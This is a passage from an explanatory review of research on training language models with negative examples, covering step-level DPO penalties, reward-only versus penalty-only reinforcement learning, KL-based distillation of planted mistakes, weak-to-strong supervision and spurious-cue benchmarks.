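Here *p* is the probability under the model in training, *p*₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected answer, so the rejected answer serves as a negative example.

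The simplest approach is to pair any correct solution with any wrong solution to the same problem. This did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning, and results got worse as the researchers added more problems. Training on such pairs rewards every step in the correct solution, including "100 × 2 = 200", and penalises every step in the wrong one, including the good steps before the mistake.

The version that worked penalized wrong solutions only up to the mistake. For each problem, the researchers took eight of the model's wrong solutions and found the first step at which the estimated chance of success was lowest. They cut each solution off after that step and used what remained as the rejected answer. The resulting model performed as well as one fine-tuned on about eight times as many problems. If errors keep falling at the rates given earlier, that corresponds to about 27% fewer errors on GSM8K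 and 10% fewer on MATH. The comparison counts problems and excludes the computation needed to sample many continuations from every step.

Another version also takes negative examples from solutions that end correctly. It cuts such a solution off at a step that is unlikely to lead to a correct answer, such as "100 × 2 = 200", and treats the shortened version as rejected. On MATH, this lowered the error rate further at every dataset size.

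Setlur and colleagues also applied step-level penalties to solutions from the model that had learned from the inserted bad steps, which raised its accuracy by more than 6%. This is close to a direct test of Goldberg's claim, because the model had picked up a bad habit from accepted examples and penalties weakened it. But they don't report what happens if the same model trains on more clean solutions instead, so we don't know whether good demonstrations could also repair the damage.

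Their theory also complicates the distinction between positive and negative examples. They prove that, with ideal step-level pairs, DPO has the same optimum as a method that samples the model's own solutions, right and wrong, and only imitates them. This method gives each step a weight of *e*^(A/β), which is never negative. With β at 0.3, the value they used for GSM8K, the bad step in the wallet solution would have a weight of 0.22 and the step that corrects it a weight of 5.3. The bad step still becomes less likely, because probabilities add up to one and its alternatives have larger weights. A training method can therefore learn from failures without directly penalising anything, provided that it has information about which steps tend to fail.

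### When the model has memorised its training problems

Setlur and colleagues studied a simpler task to see when penalties stop working. They gave a small version of GPT-2 a map, written as a jumbled list of links, in which two paths lead away from a central point. The model had to write out the path from the centre to a given end point, such as 8, 17, 14, 13. Only the first move was difficult, because choosing it properly required tracing the path backwards from the end. After that, the model could copy each move from the list.

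Supervised fine-tuning quickly teaches the model to copy the links, but not to choose the correct path. The model can lower its training loss further by memorising the right first move for each training map, which doesn't help with new maps. A model that has learned only to follow either path gets about half of the new maps right. The correct paths in the training data contradict the rule "take either path", but the model can memorise them as exceptions and keep the rule.

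Step-level penalties sharply reduced test error when they began after 60 or 200 rounds of fine-tuning, but made no difference when they began after 580. By then the model had memorised the training maps so well that it rarely chose a wrong first move on them, so there was almost nothing to penalise. It would presumably have made more of these mistakes on new maps.

A related failure can occur in mathematics. If a model includes a useless step in nearly every attempt and usually reaches the right answer anyway, the step will seem harmless or even helpful, and further training may reinforce it.

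### Scoring answers with a second model

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, used multiple-choice questions to separate the effects of training on right and wrong answers. Their main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The language model Mistral-7B answered 60% correctly before fine-tuning and 66% after training on 6,615 questions with correct answers.

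They then trained a second copy of Mistral on the same questions with wrong answers. To answer a test question, their method scores each option by its log probability under the first model minus its log probability under the second, then picks the option with the highest score. This raised accuracy to 81%.

One question is "What can a flower become?" The correct answer is "a fruit", and "a leaf" is one of the wrong answers. Suppose the first model gives "a leaf" a log-probability of −1.0 and "a fruit" −1.2, so it would choose the leaf. The second model, which has learned to give wrong answers, gives the leaf −0.8 and the fruit −1.6. Subtracting the second model's log-probabilities from the first's gives −0.2 for the leaf and +0.4 for the fruit, so the combined method chooses the fruit.

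Neither model receives a penalty during training. The second learns by imitating incorrect demonstrations, which count as evidence against an answer only after the subtraction. The method can rank a list of options but can't easily write an answer, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot would make fewer mistakes.

A few hundred wrong answers produced most of the improvement. Increasing their number from 64 to 128, which took only eight more training updates, raised accuracy by nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one point. The method worked almost as well when the first model had no fine-tuning on correct answers. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the scientific knowledge was already in the model, since wrong answers to a few hundred questions can't supply the correct answers to others.

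Wrong answers worked best when they were options for the same question. This fits computer scientist Patrick Winston's 1970 suggestion that learners benefit most from near misses. For example, "salt water" is a near miss for "Which substance is a compound?", where the correct answer is "table salt". But even text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano", raised accuracy to 70%, although it contains no information about chemistry. This is probably because subtraction also cancels out whatever makes an answer likely regardless of the question, such as common wording.

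The second model could also have learned to recognise how test writers phrase wrong options. This can't explain the whole gain on ARC, because wrong options from other ARC questions have the same style and helped less than those from the same question. The concern is greater for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a short text. Accuracy there rose from 85% with correct answers alone to 96%, but a language model wrote the wrong endings, so a model that could detect machine-written text would do well on the test.

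Hamdan and Yuret also measured how each kind of training changed the probabilities of the answer options. Training on correct answers made correct options more likely but hardly made plausible wrong ones less likely. Training on wrong answers made wrong options much more likely and correct ones less likely, although the model had seen no correct answers during fine-tuning. Correct examples moved the model towards the right subject, and wrong examples that were nearly right helped it distinguish the right answer from similar wrong ones.

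### Rewards alone and penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with only half of the usual reinforcement signal. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem. One version of the experiment only rewarded correct solutions, and the other only penalised wrong ones. Both versions used fresh solutions from the model, so comparing them separates the effect of penalties from the effect of training on the model's own outputs.

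The researchers measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. To estimate it for one problem, they drew *n* solutions, counted the *c* correct ones and calculated the chance that a random selection of *k* would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They then averaged this over all the problems. Training can raise a model's average with one try while lowering its average with many. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems on each try. Its average is 50% with one try and 99.6% with eight. If training raises its chance on one problem to 100% but lowers the other to 10%, the average rises to 55% with one try and falls to about 78% with eight.

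The table gives the percentage solved on MATH and on two sets of competition problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries | AMC23, 1 try | AMC23, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
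| Penalties and weak rewards | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training only with rewards for correct solutions clearly improved accuracy on a single try, and on the two competition sets, AIME and AMC23, it did slightly better than training only with penalties. But on MATH, the rewarded model solved fewer problems than the untrained one when each had four or more tries. With 256 tries, the gap was 5.7 percentage points, or almost 300 of the 5,000 test problems. On AIME and AMC23, the differences at 256 tries amount to only a few problems each.

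Rewarding one good solution makes the others less likely, and the model's outputs quickly became less varied when training used only rewards. They stayed about as varied as before when training used only penalties. Once a useful method becomes rare, it seldom appears in the model's samples, so training can't reinforce it.

A second experiment suggests that training with rewards alone can keep a worse habit in place. Qwen3-4B can either reason at length before answering or answer more directly. In its reasoning mode, it solves 94.5% of MATH problems on a single try. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode to see whether it would use abilities it already had. Penalties alone brought it to 94.0%, and a standard method that combines rewards with penalties brought it to 93.9%. Rewards alone brought no improvement, and the model kept strengthening its usual way of answering.

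Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates with penalties alone. Adding rewards at a tenth of the penalties' weight avoided this decline, and the combination tied with another standard method for the best single-try score on MATH. The experiment therefore supports training on both correct and wrong answers, with more weight on the wrong ones than usual.

### Making mistakes more convincing

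If near misses are the most useful wrong answers, a developer could produce them deliberately. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write solutions that look sound but end with a wrong answer. They gave the highest reward to solutions with a wrong final answer, the correct format and reasoning that two automatic judges rated highly. They then used this model's solutions as the rejected answers in DPO and the target model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones.

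They started with three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems and two of science questions. The table gives the change in the average score, in percentage points, recalculated from the seven individual scores. (The averages printed in the paper divide the sum of seven scores by eight.)

| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
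|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise ordinary wrong solutions | −0.7 | −4.4 | −0.6 |
| Penalise wrong solutions from a model trained with a simpler judge | −0.9 | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| Penalise convincing wrong solutions | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Imitate wrong solutions | −1.8 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

Only convincing mistakes helped all three models, which agrees with Hamdan and Yuret's result. Ordinary wrong solutions failed, as they had with older models when Setlur and colleagues paired whole solutions arbitrarily.

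The gains are small and well below the 2.03% claimed in the abstract. On Qwen2.5-7B, the whole improvement comes from the ARC science questions, where the score rose from 85.7% to 90.4%. The average over the other six tests fell slightly. Di and colleagues emphasise a rise from 11.0% to 14.7% on AIME 2024, but that test has only 30 problems, so the model solved only about one more problem per attempt. The results are stronger evidence that badly chosen negative examples do harm than that convincing ones help much.

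### What else could explain the gains

Experiments often combine training on a model's own solutions with penalising its mistakes. Setlur and colleagues found that training on the model's own solutions helps even without the penalty. Several results suggest that information about mistakes also has a separate effect. Zhu and colleagues used the model's own solutions in both halves of their experiment, and Hamdan and Yuret got large gains from wrong answers that the model hadn't written.

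In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in several ways, using one fixed set of its own solutions. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 2,069 problems, for a total of 66,208, of which 14,896 were wrong. Every method that used the wrong solutions as negative examples did better than fine-tuning on the correct ones alone. The correct-only version fell 7.5% below the starting model on AIME 2024. The researchers suspect that the model had already trained on many of the 2,069 problems, in which case it would learn little from more correct solutions to them.

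Penalizing the right steps also matters more in long solutions, because a model may correct one mistake and then make another. Yang and colleagues had two automatic judges assess each step in the wrong solutions. When both judged a step correct, the researchers reduced its penalty or even rewarded it. This gave the best results, which supports Setlur and colleagues' case for judging steps separately.

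These experiments don't show that penalties can teach a model a rule it hasn't already partly learned. As the token-level analysis showed, a penalty mostly raises the probability of outputs that were already likely. That works well when the right answer is the model's second most likely one, as often seems to be the case when a pretrained model answers school science questions. If the model assigns almost no probability to the right method, a single correct demonstration would be more informative than a penalty.

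The choice of model also matters. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, while models from other families mostly do not. Zhu and colleagues used the same model, so part of its rise from 63.2% to 75.7% under penalties alone may have little to do with which solutions were penalised. Repeating the experiment with random penalties would show how much. This is less of a worry for the comparison between rewards and penalties, and it doesn't affect the results on Mistral, Llama or DeepSeek models. But the only Llama model in Di and colleagues' experiment had the smallest gain.

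Nearly all these experiments use questions with one right answer that a program can check. When people ask for advice or an essay, a judge will sometimes reject a good answer, and training will then push the model away from it. Di and colleagues' work suggests how much harm this can do. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, they stopped requiring the negative examples to be wrong, so some could be correct. The average mathematics score fell to 27.0%, compared with 34.5% for the full method and 33.3% for the model before any of this training.

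## Experiments that plant mistakes in the demonstrations

A model trained on demonstrations learns to make each mistake as often as the demonstrations do. If the model always chooses its most likely answer, a mistake shared by 30% of the demonstrations won't appear in its output, but one shared by 60% will appear every time. If 60% of the demonstrations are wrong but split evenly among twelve different mistakes, each mistake has a share of only 5%, so the model chooses the right answer, which has a share of 40%.

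The harm should therefore depend on how similar the mistakes are as well as how many there are. Researchers can test this by choosing which mistakes to plant. Students often copied a single repeated mistake, but models trained on thousands of solutions with wrong final answers learned almost as much as they did from solutions with correct ones.

### Closing a list one item early

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, planted a mistake that is easy to count. The task is to read eight items, such as products that match a shopping query, and return a list with a score for each. They fine-tuned teacher models on lists, 20% of which stopped after the seventh item. The teachers closed the list early in 19% to 22% of their samples. The students, smaller models that had learned the task from complete lists, made this mistake in at most one sample out of 808.

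One way to train a student is to fine-tune it on lists that the teacher has written. Another is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own list and training compares the two models' probabilities at every token. There are two common ways to measure the difference. If *p* stands for the student's probabilities and *q* for the teacher's, they are

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v q_v \log \frac{q_v}{p_v} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

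where the sums run over every token *v* that could come next. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student rarely writes something that the teacher often writes. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so it is large when the student often writes something that the teacher rarely would. Both are zero when the two models agree exactly. With unlimited training, either should bring the student to the teacher's error rate.

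In these experiments, forward KL samples a token from the teacher at each position and makes the student more likely to produce it. This is positive-only training in contexts the student has reached. Reverse KL instead uses the token the student wrote, making it more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one.

The table gives the teacher's error rate and the rise in the student's error rate, in percentage points. Fine-tuning on the teacher's lists took 71 training steps, and the other two methods took 42.

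| Student | Teacher's error rate | Fine-tuning on the teacher's lists | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | 19.8 | 13.4 | Under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | 20.5 | 19.7 | Under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | 23.2 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 22.6 | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, every student left lists incomplete about as often as its teacher did, even though about four-fifths of the teacher's lists were complete. Every student trained with forward KL also learned this mistake, while students trained with reverse KL did not.

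The same split appeared when the planted mistake was a repeated item in the middle of the list, and with two mistakes in database queries. In one of the query experiments, the teacher added a fixed sentence after 14.4% of its queries. Students trained with forward KL kept writing after 25.2% of theirs, but none wrote the teacher's sentence. They had learned to continue after a query, but usually wrote another query instead. This fits the method, which trains only on contexts that the student reaches, so a student that has hardly ever begun the sentence gets almost no training in finishing it.

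### Why reverse KL left the mistake behind

Forward KL pushes a token's score just as ordinary positive examples do, with the teacher's probability in place of the token's frequency in the data. Reverse KL adds a factor:

$$\text{forward push on } v = q_v - p_v \qquad\qquad \text{reverse push on } v = p_v\left(\log\frac{q_v}{p_v} + \text{reverse KL}\right)$$

The student's own probability *pᵥ* multiplies the whole reverse push. Suppose the teacher closes the list after the seventh item 20% of the time and the student does so 0.07% of the time. The forward push towards closing is 0.199 and the reverse push is 0.004, almost 50 times smaller. Reverse KL hardly acts on the teacher's preference because the student almost never closes the list there.

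Reverse KL does not seem to pass on less of the mistake just because it takes smaller steps. At ten times the learning rate, it changed the student's parameters more than forward KL did and still raised the error rate by less than one point, compared with 22.9 points for forward KL. (In some of these runs, the mistake appeared and then faded before the last step.) Li and colleagues also tested whether the student avoids the mistake only because it never samples it, which would leave training with nothing to grade. They computed reverse KL over the whole vocabulary at every position, and on Qwen3 the mistake still appeared in only 2 of 4,000 lists.

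They then changed the gradient, which is the direction and size of the update, only at the decision right after the seventh item. They enlarged the reverse-KL gradient there to the size it would have under forward KL and kept its direction. The mistake then appeared in 818 of 4,000 lists on Qwen3, and on Llama it rose from none to 584 of 2,424. On Qwen3, only tripling the gradient at that point raised the error rate to 7.2%.

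The opposite change, shrinking forward KL's gradient at the same decision to its size under reverse KL, lowered the error rate from about 17% to 8.8% on Qwen3 and from about 20% to zero on Llama. Together, these tests show that the size of the update at one decision largely determines whether a student picks up this mistake within 42 steps.

The formula predicts speed much less reliably. It predicted that no Qwen3 student would adopt the mistake within 210 steps, but some did. All of a network's decisions share the same parameters, so updates from elsewhere in the list can change a rare decision more than its own small updates do.

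### How the mistake can still get through

Reverse KL stops protecting a student that already makes the mistake occasionally. Li and colleagues gave some Qwen3 students a slight tendency to close early by including a few shortened lists in their first fine-tuning. After 42 steps of training with reverse KL, the mistake rate rose by only one percentage point in students that started at 0.05%, but by 11.7 points in those that started at 0.11%. For Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%. At a rate of 0.11%, the mistake appears about once in 900 samples, so a developer who checks a few hundred outputs would probably conclude that the student never makes it.

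A student can also pick up one mistake while correcting another. The researchers made a student that often ran past the eighth item and never closed the list early. The teacher usually closed after the eighth item, and reverse KL taught the student to do the same, but the student's rate of closing after the seventh item also rose by 9.0 points. A teacher without the planted mistake corrected the overrun just as well and caused almost no early closing. The strong training signal to close after the eighth item probably also made the student more likely to close after the seventh, because the two behaviors share parameters.

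Longer training also leads some runs to adopt the mistake. After 210 steps with reverse KL, three of eight Qwen3 runs had reached the teacher's error rate, while the other five still made the mistake on at most one list in 800. On the same task, two of eight Olmo runs and one of 24 Llama runs adopted the mistake. On a different task, scoring product reviews, none of the eight runs in either family adopted it.

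In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times the update budget, a student trained with reverse KL learned its teacher's characteristic phrases whether or not the student had used them before. Reverse KL therefore delays some mistakes but can't serve as a general filter. The evidence for the delay comes from mistakes determined by a single token, at one low learning rate.

### Errors that the likeliest answer hides

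Language models are often tested with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token. The opening example suggests that this should hide a mistake with a 20% share and expose one with a large majority, and the Qwen3 results are consistent with this. When the student learned from the original teacher, it closed early in samples at about the teacher's rate, but its greedy outputs stayed almost perfect. Li and colleagues also made teachers that closed early on 48% and 78% of samples. Students trained on these teachers with forward KL had error rates of 25% and 63%. With greedy decoding, the first student still produced valid lists 94% to 96% of the time, but the second did so only 16% to 21% of the time.

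Greedy decoding sometimes reveals a mistake that the student makes in only a minority of samples. On Olmo, where the student closed early in 23% of samples, greedy validity fell to about 90%. The probability of a mistake varies by prompt, so an error that averages 23% can still be the most likely choice on some prompts.

The way developers score broken outputs can also affect which model they choose. If a program skips the lists it can't read and averages the quality of the rest, a model that often writes broken lists can score higher than a healthy one. The researchers compared saved versions of models in 13 groups that contained both healthy and failing versions. When they chose by the quality of the readable lists alone, they picked a failing version in eight groups, about twice the rate expected by chance, but they never picked one when they scored unreadable lists as zero. Thirteen groups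 are too few to measure the difference precisely, but scoring unreadable lists as zero takes no extra work.

### Wrong solutions that teach almost as well as right ones

If students copy mistakes in proportion to their frequency, training them only on wrong solutions should severely harm their performance. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had the model Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, then sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was correct, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. They fine-tuned one copy of each student on the correct set and another on the wrong set.

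The table shows the average score on five mathematics tests, in percent, after training with the usual loss.

| Student | Before training | After correct solutions | After wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

On average across these students and two loss functions, those trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones and kept 94.7% of the improvement. Llama did worse, keeping only 79% of the improvement with the usual loss.

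The students didn't even learn the wrong answers to the problems they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of its training problems before training, 34.6% after training only on wrong solutions to them, and 36.4% after training on correct solutions.

These students evidently knew a good deal before training. Qwen3-4B-Base initially solved 62.8% of the test problems at least once in 16 tries, though it averaged only 19.1% on a single try. Training on wrong solutions more than doubled the single-try average but raised the 16-try score only to 69.5%, compared with 69.6% for correct solutions. So training mostly made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. In another test, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 643 problems that it already solved at least seven times out of eight. It improved about as much as it did after training on 3,000 random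 problems.

They call this the Behavioral Hypothesis, the idea that distillation of this kind mainly teaches a student to organise what it knows into a long, structured solution. The evidence supports this for students that already know the mathematics, but it has much less bearing on a student that would have to learn it from the demonstrations.

Yu and colleagues also recommend adding wrong solutions when correct ones are scarce. A student trained on 512 correct solutions scored 20.4%, and adding five wrong ones for each correct one raised the score to 26.4%. But the second student was trained on six times as many solutions, so a fair test would compare it with a student trained on the same number of solutions, all correct.

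### Do wrong solutions transfer better?

*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes the bolder claim that training on wrong solutions generalises *better* to other subjects than training on correct ones. The paper calls the wrong solutions "negative", but the students learn to imitate them, so in the terms used here they are incorrect demonstrations. Qwen3-8B wrote all the solutions. The students, some smaller and some larger than Qwen3-8B, trained on balanced sets of either correct or wrong solutions. The table shows average scores, in percent, for students trained on mathematics.

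| Student | Mathematics, after correct | Mathematics, after wrong | General reasoning, after correct | General reasoning, after wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

The differences in general reasoning are large and consistent. Training the students on general-knowledge questions and testing them on mathematics instead gave a smaller advantage, and none for the 14B and 32B models.

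Tian and colleagues attribute the advantage to variety, arguing that there are more ways to get a problem wrong than right, and that this variety keeps the student from settling on shortcuts. Their classification of the errors casts doubt on this explanation. An automatic judge put 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions (71%) into a single category called "Evaluation System". Only 195 had logical errors and 27 had calculation errors. If the category means what its name suggests, most of these solutions were marked wrong because of the answer key or the checking program, and many may have been correct. The wrong solutions to general-knowledge questions had far more logical errors, yet they transferred less well.

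Part of the gap may also exist because training on the correct set made the model worse. Llama scored 66.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, before any training, 42.0% after training on correct mathematics solutions, and 62.1% after training on wrong ones. Students trained on correct mathematics solutions may get used to ending with a number and stop giving the letter that a multiple-choice test requires.

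Results from Hou, Zhang and colleagues' *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) make this more plausible. After fine-tuning on correct mathematics solutions from a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Guessing would score about 10%, so the model was probably giving answers in a format the grader couldn't parse. A "general reasoning" score can therefore reflect the format of a model's answers as well as its reasoning.

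Hou and colleagues wanted to compare fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on equal terms. Reinforcement learning uses every solution the model samples, right or wrong, so they built a fine-tuning set of the same size by adding about 98,000 wrong solutions to 39,000 correct ones. The student learned to imitate all of them, although about 70% ended in a wrong answer. Its general-reasoning average still improved to 43.7%, close to the 43.8% from reinforcement learning.

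The researchers then replaced about 10,000 of the 98,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones, and the average was 43.4%. This suggests that the wrong solutions did no more harm than correct ones would have, but replacing all of them would be a much stronger test.

### One repeated habit and many different slips

The list experiment and the experiments on wrong solutions seem to give conflicting results about whether students copy mistakes, but they involve different kinds of mistakes. In the list experiment, every mistake is the same choice at the same point, so it makes up about 20% of the choices there. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem typically contains many correct steps and one or two errors, which occur in different places from one wrong solution to the next.

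Yu and colleagues give an example. The problem is to multiply

$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}$$

Almost everything cancels, leaving 2008/4, or 502. In the wrong solution, the model rewrites each fraction as (*k* + 1)/*k* and cancels the terms correctly, but it starts from *k* = 2 instead of *k* = 1 and gets 503/2. A student that imitates this solution copies the wrong starting value along with several correct steps.

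Suppose every demonstration has 20 steps and exactly one of them is wrong, equally often at each position. Every demonstration then ends in a wrong answer, but at any given step, 95% of them show the right move. A student model that always takes the most likely step solves every problem. One that samples each step independently, at the frequencies in the data, gets all 20 right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If every demonstration instead contains the same mistake at the same step, both models fail every time.

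This also explains why Setlur and colleagues found that bad steps did harm even in solutions with the right final answer. They had inserted similar steps over and over. Sorting solutions by their final answer doesn't separate repeated mistakes from scattered ones, because solutions with correct answers can repeat the same kind of mistake, and those with wrong answers can still be mostly good mathematics.

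Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong solutions are nearly right and that their result applies mainly to local slips. Nobody has yet trained a separate student on each type of wrong solution, which would show which mistakes are harmless. Average accuracy can also hide a copied mistake. If a teacher always mishandles one kind of problem, and that kind makes up 1% of a test, a student that copies the habit loses at most one percentage point.

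### The cost of ignoring unlikely tokens

Reverse KL gives little weight to tokens that the student rarely writes, and some of those tokens might be useful. Li and colleagues leave that question open, but Yu and colleagues report something close to a test of it. Besides the usual loss, −log *p*, they tried a loss of −*p*, which multiplies each token's gradient by the student's probability for the correct token. Like reverse KL, this loss has little effect on tokens to which the student gives low probability.

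The −*p* loss helped a great deal on short, simple solutions averaging 426 tokens. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 37.4% with it and 22.8% with the usual loss. Yu and colleagues suggest that most of the unlikely tokens in such solutions are noise, so ignoring them helps the student. On long solutions averaging 9,062 tokens, the usual loss did better, with 45.6% against 40.5% for −*p*. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 46.4% and 17.0%.

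A method that ignores unlikely tokens ignores rare good ideas along with rare mistakes. Long solutions contain moves that an untrained student seldom makes, such as stopping to doubt a result or trying another method. Qwen2.5-7B apparently also failed to learn when to finish after training with −*p*. Its answers averaged about 29,000 tokens, compared with 14,000 after training with the usual loss.

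### Students that do better than their demonstrators

When demonstrators make different mistakes, a student can become better than any of them. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues called this transcendence and demonstrated it with chess. They trained a small language model on records of games by players rated up to 1000. With a low sampling temperature, the model played at a rating of about 1500.

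Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely choices. The model divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them to add up to one. Suppose 40% of the players a model learned from find the best move in some position, and 12% choose each of five weaker moves. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move's probability rises from 40% to 69%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The model in effect picks the players' most common move, which is the best one here because their mistakes are split among five others.

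The vote helps only when the players make different mistakes. If most weak players make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes the model repeat it every time. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them, which they attribute to less variety in that data.

When all the demonstrations come from one source, a model can't average out errors across demonstrators. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this case by fine-tuning strong student models on labels from a much weaker supervisor model. The students usually did better than their supervisor, which means they did not copy all of its errors. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically closed about half the performance gap between that supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Larger students agreed with the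 supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although all were trained to match its labels.

The improvement has to come from what the student learned in pretraining, as it does in the experiments on wrong solutions. The supervisor's labels indicate which task to do, and the student's knowledge conflicts with many of the errors. That knowledge doesn't help when the student has the same misconception. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that gains from a weak supervisor depend heavily on the two models having different knowledge. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which would make this kind of correction less dependable.

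### Teachers that follow a student's mistake

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher can correct the student from any point the student reaches. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this by cutting off a student's wrong solutions at various points and letting the teacher finish them. The test used 85 wrong solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve. Starting from scratch, the teacher got 82% right. Starting about seven-eighths of the way through the student's solution, it got 29% right, and 35% of its continuations ended in the student's wrong answer, compared with 1% from scratch. When the student's solution was correct, the teacher's accuracy never fell below 93%, so the length of the student's text alone can't explain the decline.

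The teacher could still find errors when asked to. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it pointed out were real, even in solutions it could rarely rescue, though this doesn't measure how many errors it missed. But ordinary distillation uses the teacher's next-token probabilities, and after a wrong step those partly reflect the wrong step. Roughly a third of all training tokens came at points from which the teacher recovered less than 20% of the time.

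To address this, the researchers have the teacher list the errors, let the student rewrite the rest of its solution using the list, and then train the student on the rewrite without including the list. This raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter student on six mathematics tests from 50.1% to 54.7%. The teacher also received the correct final answer while listing the errors, but this accounted for only a minor part of the benefit. Removing the answer lowered the score by 0.85 points, while removing the list of errors lowered it by 5.9.

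## Experiments that plant a spurious pattern and try to remove it

Correct examples can also mislead a model, as when the cows in them always stand on grass. To study this, researchers plant a spurious pattern, or cue, in a dataset. They keep the labels correct but pair the cue with a particular label in most training examples, then test the model on examples where the cue appears with a different label.

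### Measuring how much a model relies on a cue

Waterbirds, a common test of this kind, has about 11,800 pictures. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appear over water and land birds over land. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) uses it alongside similar datasets. Spawrious pairs dog breeds with landscapes such as desert or snow, while UrbanCars has two cues at once, the background and a second object. CelebA contains celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, a pattern already present in the photographs.

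Researchers who choose which examples contain a spurious cue can tell whether the cue caused a change in the model. By varying the share of examples that contain it, they can also measure how large that share must be to change the model. But they can't learn from a planted cue how often similar cues, such as a hospital's markings on its X-rays, occur in ordinary training data.

Suppose 95 of 100 training pictures follow the cue. The table compares three imaginary classifiers. One uses only the background, one relies mostly on the background but also uses the bird, and one uses only the bird but recognises it just 90% of the time.

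| | Training pictures | Background only | Mostly background | Bird only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | 48 | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Waterbird over land | 2 | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| Land bird over land | 47 | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Land bird over water | 3 | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Average over all 100 pictures | | 95% | 95.4% | 90% |
| Average over the four groups | | 50% | 71.5% | 90% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 40% | 90% |

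On new pictures with the same mix, the classifier that uses only the bird has the lowest average accuracy. A developer who looked only at that average would choose the one that relies mostly on the background, although it gets 60% of waterbirds over land wrong. Worst-group accuracy reveals the fault. With *G* groups, one for each combination of label and cue, it is

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min(\text{Acc}_1, \text{Acc}_2, \ldots, \text{Acc}_G)$$

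Sorting the test pictures into groups requires knowing the cue. Even methods that don't use these groups during training usually need them to choose settings such as the learning rate, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge of their own method. A high worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model relies on cues that nobody has thought of.

### How few counterexamples make a difference

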